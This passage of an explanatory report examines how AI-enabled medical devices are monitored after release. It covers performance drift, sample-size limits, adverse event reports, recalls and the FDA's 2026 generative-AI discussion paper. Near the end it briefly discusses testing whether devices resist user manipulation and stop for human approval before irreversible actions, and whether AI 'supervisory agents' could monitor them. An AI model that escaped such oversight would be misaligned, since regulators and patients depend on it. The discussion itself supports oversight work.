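Another option is to let software produce the answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. This is fast and cheap, but even a low error rate can distort the comparison when a disease is rare. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease, and the language model recognizes all of them but wrongly labels 1% of healthy patients as sick. About half of the patients it labels sick will then be healthy. An imaging tool with a true sensitivity of 90% will appear to detect only about 50% of cases, assuming the two systems make their mistakes independently. Coombs and colleagues' system therefore has people inspect the cases where the report and the prediction disagree.

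### Predictions that change the outcome

A model that predicts future events is harder to judge than one that detects an existing condition, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray, because doctors act on its predictions, which can change the outcome.

A model can appear to get much worse because doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a "victim of its own success". Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 25 who deteriorate. Its true sensitivity is 80% (100 of 125), and half of its alerts are correct. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 100 deteriorations. In the records, only 20% of the alerts (40 of 200) now appear correct, and sensitivity appears to be 62% (40 of 65).

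*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations in which the model never changed. When the model raised patients' chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a good model.

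They correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example above, adding 60 to the 40 correct alerts restores the true figure of 50%. In the simulations, the corrected figures came close to the true values. In a hospital, however, the method requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways nobody recorded. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

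A hospital could instead withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This measurement is much more trustworthy, but once doctors rely on a model, withholding its warnings could put patients at risk.

The bias can also run the other way. If doctors give up on aggressive treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die and the prediction will count as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after release while harming patients, and that a loss of accuracy can be a sign of benefit. Regulators therefore can't judge whether a predictive model is safe from its accuracy alone.

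### How many patients a test needs

Even when the answers are prompt and correct, there may be too few of them. Suppose a manufacturer wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90%, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 253

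where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

Only patients who have the disease count toward the 253, because scans of healthy patients can't be used to measure sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, the manufacturer needs about 25,300 scans, which takes just over five months at 5,000 a month. If it updates the product every three months, it replaces each version before collecting enough scans to test that version by this standard. Each version would be used on only about 150 patients with the disease, and a test on 150 would miss the fall in sensitivity more than a third of the time.

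The calculation assumes that the original 90% is known exactly, which lowers the number of patients needed. If the manufacturer had to measure the old and new versions on separate groups of patients, it would need about 540 patients with the disease, or nearly 11 months, for each version.

Larger failures are much easier to find. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes only 69 patients with the disease, or about six weeks. Ten hospitals of this size could supply 253 patients in about two weeks, although their average could hide a failure at one of them. Failures in subgroups are harder to find. If one in ten patients with the disease is X-rayed with a portable scanner, a single hospital would need about 50 months to test the tool on those patients alone, nearly as long as the 51 months that a surveillance order can ordinarily take to produce its last data.

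Small samples can also make a product look better than it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a tool's sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% between two periods with 59 and 46 scans, and suggests that the tool may have adapted to feedback. But detecting 11 of 13 positive scans and then 10 of 11 would give those percentages, so a single patient could account for the difference.

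### What an average over versions hides

Combining data from successive versions to get enough patients can hide a decline in performance. Suppose a study requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The first version detects 92% of cases, and its successor detects 82%. If half of the cases come from each version, the combined sensitivity is 87%, so the product passes even though the only version still in use fails.

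More data corrects this slowly. The average will not fall to 85% until 70% of the cases come from the second version. If the first version was in use for three months, that takes another seven months, and by then a manufacturer with a three-month cycle will have released two more versions. Pooling can also be unfair to a manufacturer, because an old version's failures count against the new version even if the manufacturer has fixed them.

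Reporting each version separately avoids the error but leaves too few patients for each.

### Charts and sequential tests

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure leaves its expected range. With 50 diseased patients a month and a normal sensitivity of 90%, the usual lower limit, three standard deviations below normal, is about 77%. If sensitivity falls to 85%, each month's result has only about a 6% chance of falling below that limit, so the alarm would take about 16 months on average.

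A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting declines because it adds them up. The tool should miss five of the 50 patients a month at 90% sensitivity and 7.5 at 85%. Each month, the analyst subtracts the midpoint, 6.25, from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. An alarm set at a total of five will catch the fall in sensitivity after four or five months on average, and false alarms will typically be years apart. That is much faster than 16 months, but still too slow for a product that changes every three months. Ansari and colleagues also point to earlier simulations in which a CUSUM method became less effective as doctors trusted the model more, because their treatment changed more of the outcomes.

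A hospital that runs a separate test each month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test sets stricter limits so that the total risk stays at 5% however often the hospital looks, and the hospital can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. If sensitivity had fallen to 85%, the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, would need an average of about 156 patients with the disease to reach a decision, instead of 253. At 50 such patients a month, that would take slightly more than three months.

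### Reference sets and frozen versions

A manufacturer can avoid the wait by testing every version on the same stored images, for which experts have already established the correct answers. With 1,000 images of collapsed lungs, it could detect a five-point fall in the score before releasing the new version. Because every version is tested on the same images, differences between patients can't explain a change in the score.

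However, a fixed test set goes out of date as scanners and patients change, and models can become tuned to it. Testing on stored images also can't show how staff respond to an alert.

A frozen earlier version, running silently alongside the current one, solves the first of these problems because both versions process data from today's patients. One example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model's first version when researchers tested it at an academic medical center in 2021. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as locally trained.

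*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of a sepsis prediction model at four health systems over 227,091 patient visits. The new version raised the alerts while the old one calculated its scores in the background. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Both versions scored the same patients, so easier cases can't explain the gap. The new version still raised many false alarms. When each health system set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

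The comparison may have overstated the live version's accuracy, because only that version could influence doctors. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, so the effect was probably not large.

Comparing a system with a frozen version also won't reveal a decline if both become worse at the same rate, because the gap between them stays the same. A company that rents a foundation model may be unable to keep the old version running after the supplier withdraws it. Even when the comparison identifies the better version, organizations may not switch to it. Epic said that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

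### Separating the model's improvement from its data

When a manufacturer updates both its model and its test data, a higher score could mean that the model improved or that the new test cases are easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA researchers, proposes three measures to separate these two effects. The paper calls its models "adaptive", but they change in distinct steps, each producing a new version with fixed parameters.

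Let *S*(model, data) be a model's score on a dataset, using any suitable measure. The three measures are:

- Learning = *S*(new model, new data) − *S*(old model, new data). This is the improvement that comes from the update.
- Potential = *S*(old model, old data) − *S*(old model, new data). This is how much harder the new data is for the old model, and so how much performance would have fallen without an update.
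- Retention = a weighted average of the new model's scores on all the earlier datasets. In the paper, each dataset counts about 61% as much as the one that came after it.

Subtracting potential from learning gives the ordinary change in score from one version to the next. In one of the paper's toy examples, two products both improve from 0.6 to 0.8. The first has a learning of zero, because its old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data. The second has a learning of 0.2, so all of its improvement comes from the new model.

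How a regulator should respond to the product whose sensitivity fell from 92% to 82% depends on how well the old version would perform on today's cases. If it would still detect 92% of them, learning is −10 points, and the manufacturer should probably bring the old version back. If it would now detect only 80%, learning is +2 points and potential is 12. In that case, the patients have become harder to diagnose, and going back to the old version would lower sensitivity further.

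Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays in three simulations, each with an initial model and four updates. They created the drift by changing the mix of images from different collections and types of X-ray equipment. Each step used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They repeated every experiment 25 times.

In the first simulation, one group of patients gradually replaced another. Learning closely followed potential, and AUROC and retention stayed fairly stable, so the model adapted without forgetting much. In the second, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the model after the initial training, which left it little room to learn. Its performance fell steadily. Retention held up but learning stayed below potential, which showed that the model was failing to adapt to new patients rather than forgetting old ones.

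The third simulation moved through three groups of patients more quickly. Performance was highest at the second update, where potential was lowest, so much of that success probably came from easier data. Performance dipped slightly when a new group arrived at the third update, but learning and retention both rose. An ordinary comparison of scores would have made the second update look better than the third.

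The method improves on comparing one score with the next, but a manufacturer still needs just as many correct answers for every new dataset and must keep its old models and data. The simulations held the share of patients with the disease constant, so they did not test label shift, the main cause of the VA algorithm's decline. The paper doesn't specify how low learning or retention can go before someone should withdraw a version.

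### Monitoring without correct answers

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, and its confidence is reliable, about 90 of them should be right. But neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that first corrects the confidence scores using cases with known answers. It corrects each class separately, because a correction that suits a large healthy group may be badly wrong for a small sick one. Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. In real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods.

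Another approach is to reweight old results to match the current mix of inputs. If an analyst knows the X-ray tool's detection rate on each type of scanner and how many cases now come from each type, they can calculate the overall rate without new diagnoses.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume the link between inputs and outcome has not changed, so they can handle many covariate shifts but may miss concept drift entirely. Confidence-based estimates also depend on good calibration, which was usually the first to fail in Kopanitsa's study. They are useful as an early warning, but a regulator shouldn't accept them as proof that a product is still safe.

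Simple counts can catch other failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped running. One stopped because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. The other stopped because the clinic had changed its technical systems. Neither model had become less accurate, and an accuracy test would not have found the problem because there were no results to test.

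Few manufacturers appear to have formal plans for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found such plans for only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the FDA. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) argues that repeatedly monitoring AI where it is used should be central to its development. Later that year, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies and hospitals detect declining performance and what prompts them to investigate. It set no requirements and proposed no threshold at which a manufacturer would have to act.

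## What injury reports and recalls show about AI-enabled devices

Much of what the public knows about failures of AI-enabled devices comes from adverse event reports and recalls. These records can show that something went wrong with a product, but rarely how often it happens or whether the AI caused the problem.

### Who has to report

Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a manufacturer to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rules cover incidents caused by user error as well as by faulty design or manufacture.

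Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients may report problems but don't have to, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. If a chest X-ray tool keeps missing collapsed lungs but a radiologist catches each one in time, neither the radiologist nor the hospital has to report this, and the manufacturer has no duty to do so until it learns of the problem.

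### Why a wrong prediction seldom becomes a report

When an infusion pump jams, a nurse can see that it has stopped, and the manufacturer can take it apart to find the cause. A missed diagnosis leaves much less evidence. If an AI X-ray tool gives a low score to an image of a collapsed lung, the patient may get worse for hours before a doctor orders another scan, and nobody may think to check the first score. The hospital records a late diagnosis, and the manufacturer never hears about the error.

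*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received a negative result from a HeartFlow heart test in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not the software. HeartFlow's report still classifies the event as an injury, which Babic and colleagues consider inaccurate. HeartFlow may well have been right to report it, since the rules cover more than faulty products. But a count of injury reports would not show that the software had worked.

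Some errors are impossible to recognize in a single patient. If a tool gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the tool may have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives 100 patients the same 80% chance, when only 30 of them have the disease. The tool is badly miscalibrated, but any one of the 70 healthy patients could be one of the 20 expected from an accurate tool.

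Drift is hard to see in individual reports for the same reason. At a hospital where the X-ray tool normally misses five cases a month, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise that to ten, and nobody could tell which five were the extra ones. Also, no one has to report a tool that is merely useless, and doctors who find its alerts unhelpful may start to ignore them.

Even a prompt and accurate report may not identify which version of the software was involved, because several updates can share one device identifier. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software updates. Unless reports record which version was running, researchers can't tell whether an update made incidents more frequent.

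### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance. The reports described 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both people who died had used DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, but the database lists these deaths without good evidence that the device caused either. In one case the caller later clarified that the death was unrelated, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

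Two products, the Dario monitor and bioMérieux's machine for identifying microbes in patients' samples, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Many of the reports on the monitor describe ordinary mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are worse than others, because nobody knows how often people use each device, and the two manufacturers may be more careful about reporting. A low count doesn't show that a device is safe, either. A remote heart-rate monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

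Basic details are often missing. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Reports on medical devices in general are more complete, with 22% lacking the date and 13% the occupation, though 90% also lack the location. For AI, the location can be essential, because accuracy can differ between hospitals. Manufacturers can't always get the missing information. DarioHealth told the FDA that one user had refused to help it troubleshoot, and a user in another case never replied.

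Other counts have similar limits. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. The remaining devices may be safe, or little used, or have faults that nobody reported. In a separate set of 266 reports cited by *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. These percentages don't measure the share of patients who were harmed, because they count only reports.

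Researchers also struggle to find the relevant reports, because regulators' device-type codes do not show which devices contain AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening many entries by hand because language-processing software was too inaccurate.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a model's training data or if the conditions in which people use it have changed substantially. These reports would make it much easier to match incidents to versions. They would not reveal changes that the manufacturer has not noticed, a limitation that Babic and colleagues accept as inevitable.

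### A surgical system before and after AI

When a product gains AI after years on sale, anyone can compare the number of reports before and after the change. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, does this for the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Until then the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports, one of them about an injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, describing injuries to at least ten people. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

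Reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). But the number of operations is unknown, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation hardly changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and lawsuits may encourage people to report events they would not otherwise have reported.

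It is also unclear which part of the system failed, if any did. Most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points, which may be separate from position tracking. The update could have disturbed the tracking too, but to find out, an investigator would need logs of the version and features running in each operation.

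Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra is right that a report shows only that the device was in use when something went wrong, but this also means that the reports can't rule out that TruDi contributed.

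Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The share of incidents caused by AI could be higher or lower, because some software problems have nothing to do with the model, and some of the other reports may describe wrong predictions that the reporter did not recognize as wrong.

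At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other incidents to how data was displayed but declined to explain each one fully. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled fetal body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. Manufacturers hold most of the evidence in such disputes, so outsiders have little with which to check their accounts.

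### What recalls add

A recall is usually better evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has concluded that the product needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. Some devices had several recalls, and counting each pairing of a recall with a device gave a total of 182. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

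About 43% of the recalls of AI-enabled devices came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This compares the timing of recalls, not their frequency. Part of the difference may come from the age of the products. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by November 2024, so a list with many new devices will contain mostly early recalls. Adjusted for this, the share of devices with a first recall is 3.4% within one year of clearance and 8.2% within five.

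Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that public companies sell more units and have larger departments looking for faults. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

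A later study makes the link with clinical evidence look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorization.

| Type of device | Number of devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
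| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without clinical studies are about three times as likely to have a recall, but the gap shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no safety problems on record, their model estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Hardware made a much clearer difference, as devices that combined it with software had more than four times the recall rate of software alone. Some recalls of AI-enabled devices are therefore probably due to hardware faults, such as a faulty part in a scanner, rather than problems with the AI model.

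Ren and colleagues report that problems with how people used a device were strongly associated with recalls. Of the 31 devices with such problems, 12 were recalled. But they seem to have recorded only whether a problem appeared at any time during the study. A recall can prompt people to report problems, so the association does not show that use problems led to the recalls or would have given early warning of them.

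For software, the most serious gap is that the data leave out updates that companies did not label as recalls, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If a manufacturer found a fault in its X-ray tool and fixed it in the next monthly release without calling the fix a recall, the fault would not appear in the study. The products that change most often could therefore have fewer recorded recalls, even if they fail as often as other products.

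### Collecting better data by agreement

The American Hospital Association and ECRI both replied to the FDA's September 2025 request for comment on real-world performance. The association sent its reply, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. ECRI is an independent nonprofit that evaluates medical technology and investigates accidents.

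On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors by AI. The network has existed since 1972 and is free and confidential. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of any danger they identify. Hospitals can use it to report wrong outputs that staff caught before they reached a patient, which they have no duty to report to the FDA. But the network relies on voluntary reports and, like the FDA's database, does not record how often a tool worked.

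ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. A survey this small can't establish how often AI makes mistakes. Its relevance to devices is also limited, because the tools respondents encountered most were "ambient scribes", which draft notes from conversations with patients and usually fall outside the device rules. The 35% who were unsure are still worrying, because people can't report errors they don't recognize.

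The FDA has given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in hospitals over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, revealed the project at a conference on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He gave no timetable for the work and named no hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyze about 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If data collection began when recruitment ended, a full year of data would be ready around March 2028.

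The project could supply much of what adverse event reports lack, including the number of patients and the cases in which a device worked correctly. But hospitals choose whether to join, and the announced terms do not require companies to hand over data, disclose which version a hospital is running or fix a device that performs badly. Only a legal power such as a surveillance order can force a company to study its product. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better than average at using and checking AI, which would make the results too favorable. Even so, a public dashboard that showed a tool getting worse could drive customers away and give the FDA a reason to issue a surveillance order.

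A hospital can stop using a tool without waiting for either. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they install a tool. Health Data Management interprets that authority as including suspending the tool across a whole unit and judging when it is safe to bring back. Schabacker also questioned how much protection a required human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has read, but unless it audits those checks, it won't know how often a quick glance catches a serious mistake.

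## Accepting less certainty before approval in return for monitoring after it

Monitoring after release currently adds to the FDA's review of a device. In August 2026 the agency asked whether monitoring could replace part of that review for generative AI devices, which accept open-ended questions and may answer the same question differently each time.

The FDA raises the question in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance years later. But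 it authorized change plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly allowed them. It could begin to accept less review in return for monitoring in the same way, one device at a time.

### Grading risk by action and consequence

The FDA suggests grading each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. It may give information without suggesting an action, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

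Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples of how risk varies. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, even though it only provides information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

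A manufacturer could not lower the grade just by changing the wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. The FDA also recognizes that a conversation can start with general information and end with instructions, and that sending too many people to hospital and sending too few are both failures.

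The agency has not specified how much evidence it would require for each position on the grid. Covington adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes.

### Testing a device the way medicine tests doctors

Examiners can't test new doctors on every patient those doctors might meet. Instead, examiners test knowledge and judgment on a sample of problems, and senior doctors then supervise the new doctors in practice. The FDA is considering a similar two-step approach for generative AI.

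The first is benchmarking, which means running the device through standard tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended role when a user tries to manipulate the device, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. Two test whether performance holds up over repeated runs and across different groups of patients. The last applies only to "agentic" devices, which carry out several steps by themselves, and includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

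The manufacturer would set the pass marks in advance. The experts who score the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Another language model could do the scoring if it were also independent of both.

The second step is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods. The manufacturer could run the device on past patients' records, test it silently alongside normal care, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which the agency would not require for every device. The law firm WSGR stresses that the FDA would examine the finished product, because the product's instructions, information sources and safeguards can make it behave quite differently from the general-purpose foundation model it is built on.

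The score a device would need is less clear. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the FDA might compare it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". By definition, about half of clinicians are better than the median one. A device that only matched the median could help patients who now see a weak doctor or none at all, and harm those who would otherwise see a good one.

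### Watching the device and controlling changes

WSGR describes three forms of monitoring that the FDA is considering:

- **Repeated benchmarking:** the manufacturer tests the device again on a fixed schedule and after events such as a change of model.
- **Sampled clinician review:** independent clinicians judge a sample of real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance.
- **Drift monitoring:** the manufacturer looks for declines in performance linked to changes in the patients, the data or parts of the model.

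The results from before release would also serve as a baseline for later changes. If a manufacturer rewrote the device's instructions or replaced its model, it could retest the same capabilities and compare the scores. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports options for controlling such changes that range from only documenting them in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorization first. Change plans are another option, though Hall Render notes that companies may find it hard to specify changes to generative AI in advance.

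Many manufacturers rent their foundation model and know little about how its developer trained it. The FDA therefore suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on each model. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

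Such a file would help with unannounced updates only if the developer chose to submit one and then kept its commitment. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### The argument for the exchange

The FDA says it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring. The argument for doing so has four steps:

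1. Nobody can fully test an open-ended system before release.
2. Monitoring can find problems that testing missed.
3. Someone will act on those findings in time.
4. The FDA can therefore accept more uncertainty when it authorizes the device.

Suppose a manufacturer tests a diabetes assistant in 3,000 simulated conversations before release and finds no dangerous errors. The true error rate could still be one in 1,000, since a device that bad would pass the test about 5% of the time. At that rate, if patients had 100,000 conversations with it each month, it would make about 100 dangerous errors. Real patients will also say things that nobody thought to simulate.

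A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the system less open-ended. UpDoc does this with a fixed dosing algorithm, which the company can test thoroughly. The language model can still pass the algorithm a wrong glucose reading, so there is still a case for the exchange. Nobody can test everything a patient might say, but a regulator can still insist on strong evidence about the most dangerous things a device can do.

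Repeated benchmarking detects declines well, but it will keep missing any weakness that nobody thought to test for before release. Clinicians who read real conversations could notice unexpected problems, but they can read only a small share. If they reviewed 200 of the 100,000 conversations each month, they would come across one of the dangerous errors about once every five months.

The best reply is that software could read every conversation, and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Suppose a supervisory program flags 80% of dangerous conversations and 1% of safe ones. It would flag 1,079 of the 100,000, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and clinicians could realistically check them all. But someone would first have to establish those error rates, and a supervisor built on the same foundation model as the device might make the same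 mistakes. A supervisor would also have no record of what happens to a patient after the conversation ends, so it might catch a wrongly recorded glucose reading but probably not a missed cancer.

Acting in time is the weakest step. Surveillance orders have seldom led to finished studies, and the burden of proof shifts to the FDA once a device is on sale. So if the FDA authorizes a device with less evidence, doubts that would have kept it off the market before approval usually won't be enough to remove it afterward.

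Software has the advantage that a manufacturer can often restore an earlier version within a day, and thresholds set in advance would leave less room to argue about whether performance had declined. But nobody has to withdraw a product that crosses a threshold unless the law or the terms of authorization require it. One solution would be an authorization that expired unless the monitoring results were good enough to renew it, which would put the burden of proof back on the manufacturer. The FDA would probably need legislation from Congress to create one.

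Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's ideas for review before sale fit within its existing processes, but its ideas for control after sale may require new powers. The agency might therefore be able to relax its review well before it could make monitoring binding.

Even if monitoring works and someone acts on it, patients will suffer some harm in the meantime. A fault that causes 100 dangerous errors a month will expose patients to 100 errors if the manufacturer finds and fixes it in one month, and to 5,100 if that takes 51 months, the longest ordinary wait for the last data from a surveillance order.

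Delaying authorization can also harm patients. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, argues that the FDA should compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. In poor and rural areas, that can mean waiting for months or getting no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a strong reason not to demand perfection. But patients without a doctor are the least likely to have someone who will notice the device's mistakes, and a device cleared for their benefit will be on sale to everyone else too.

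Accepting less certainty before approval in return for later monitoring is easiest to defend for functions whose errors do limited harm and are discovered quickly, such as advice on poison ivy. It is much harder to defend for insulin dosing.

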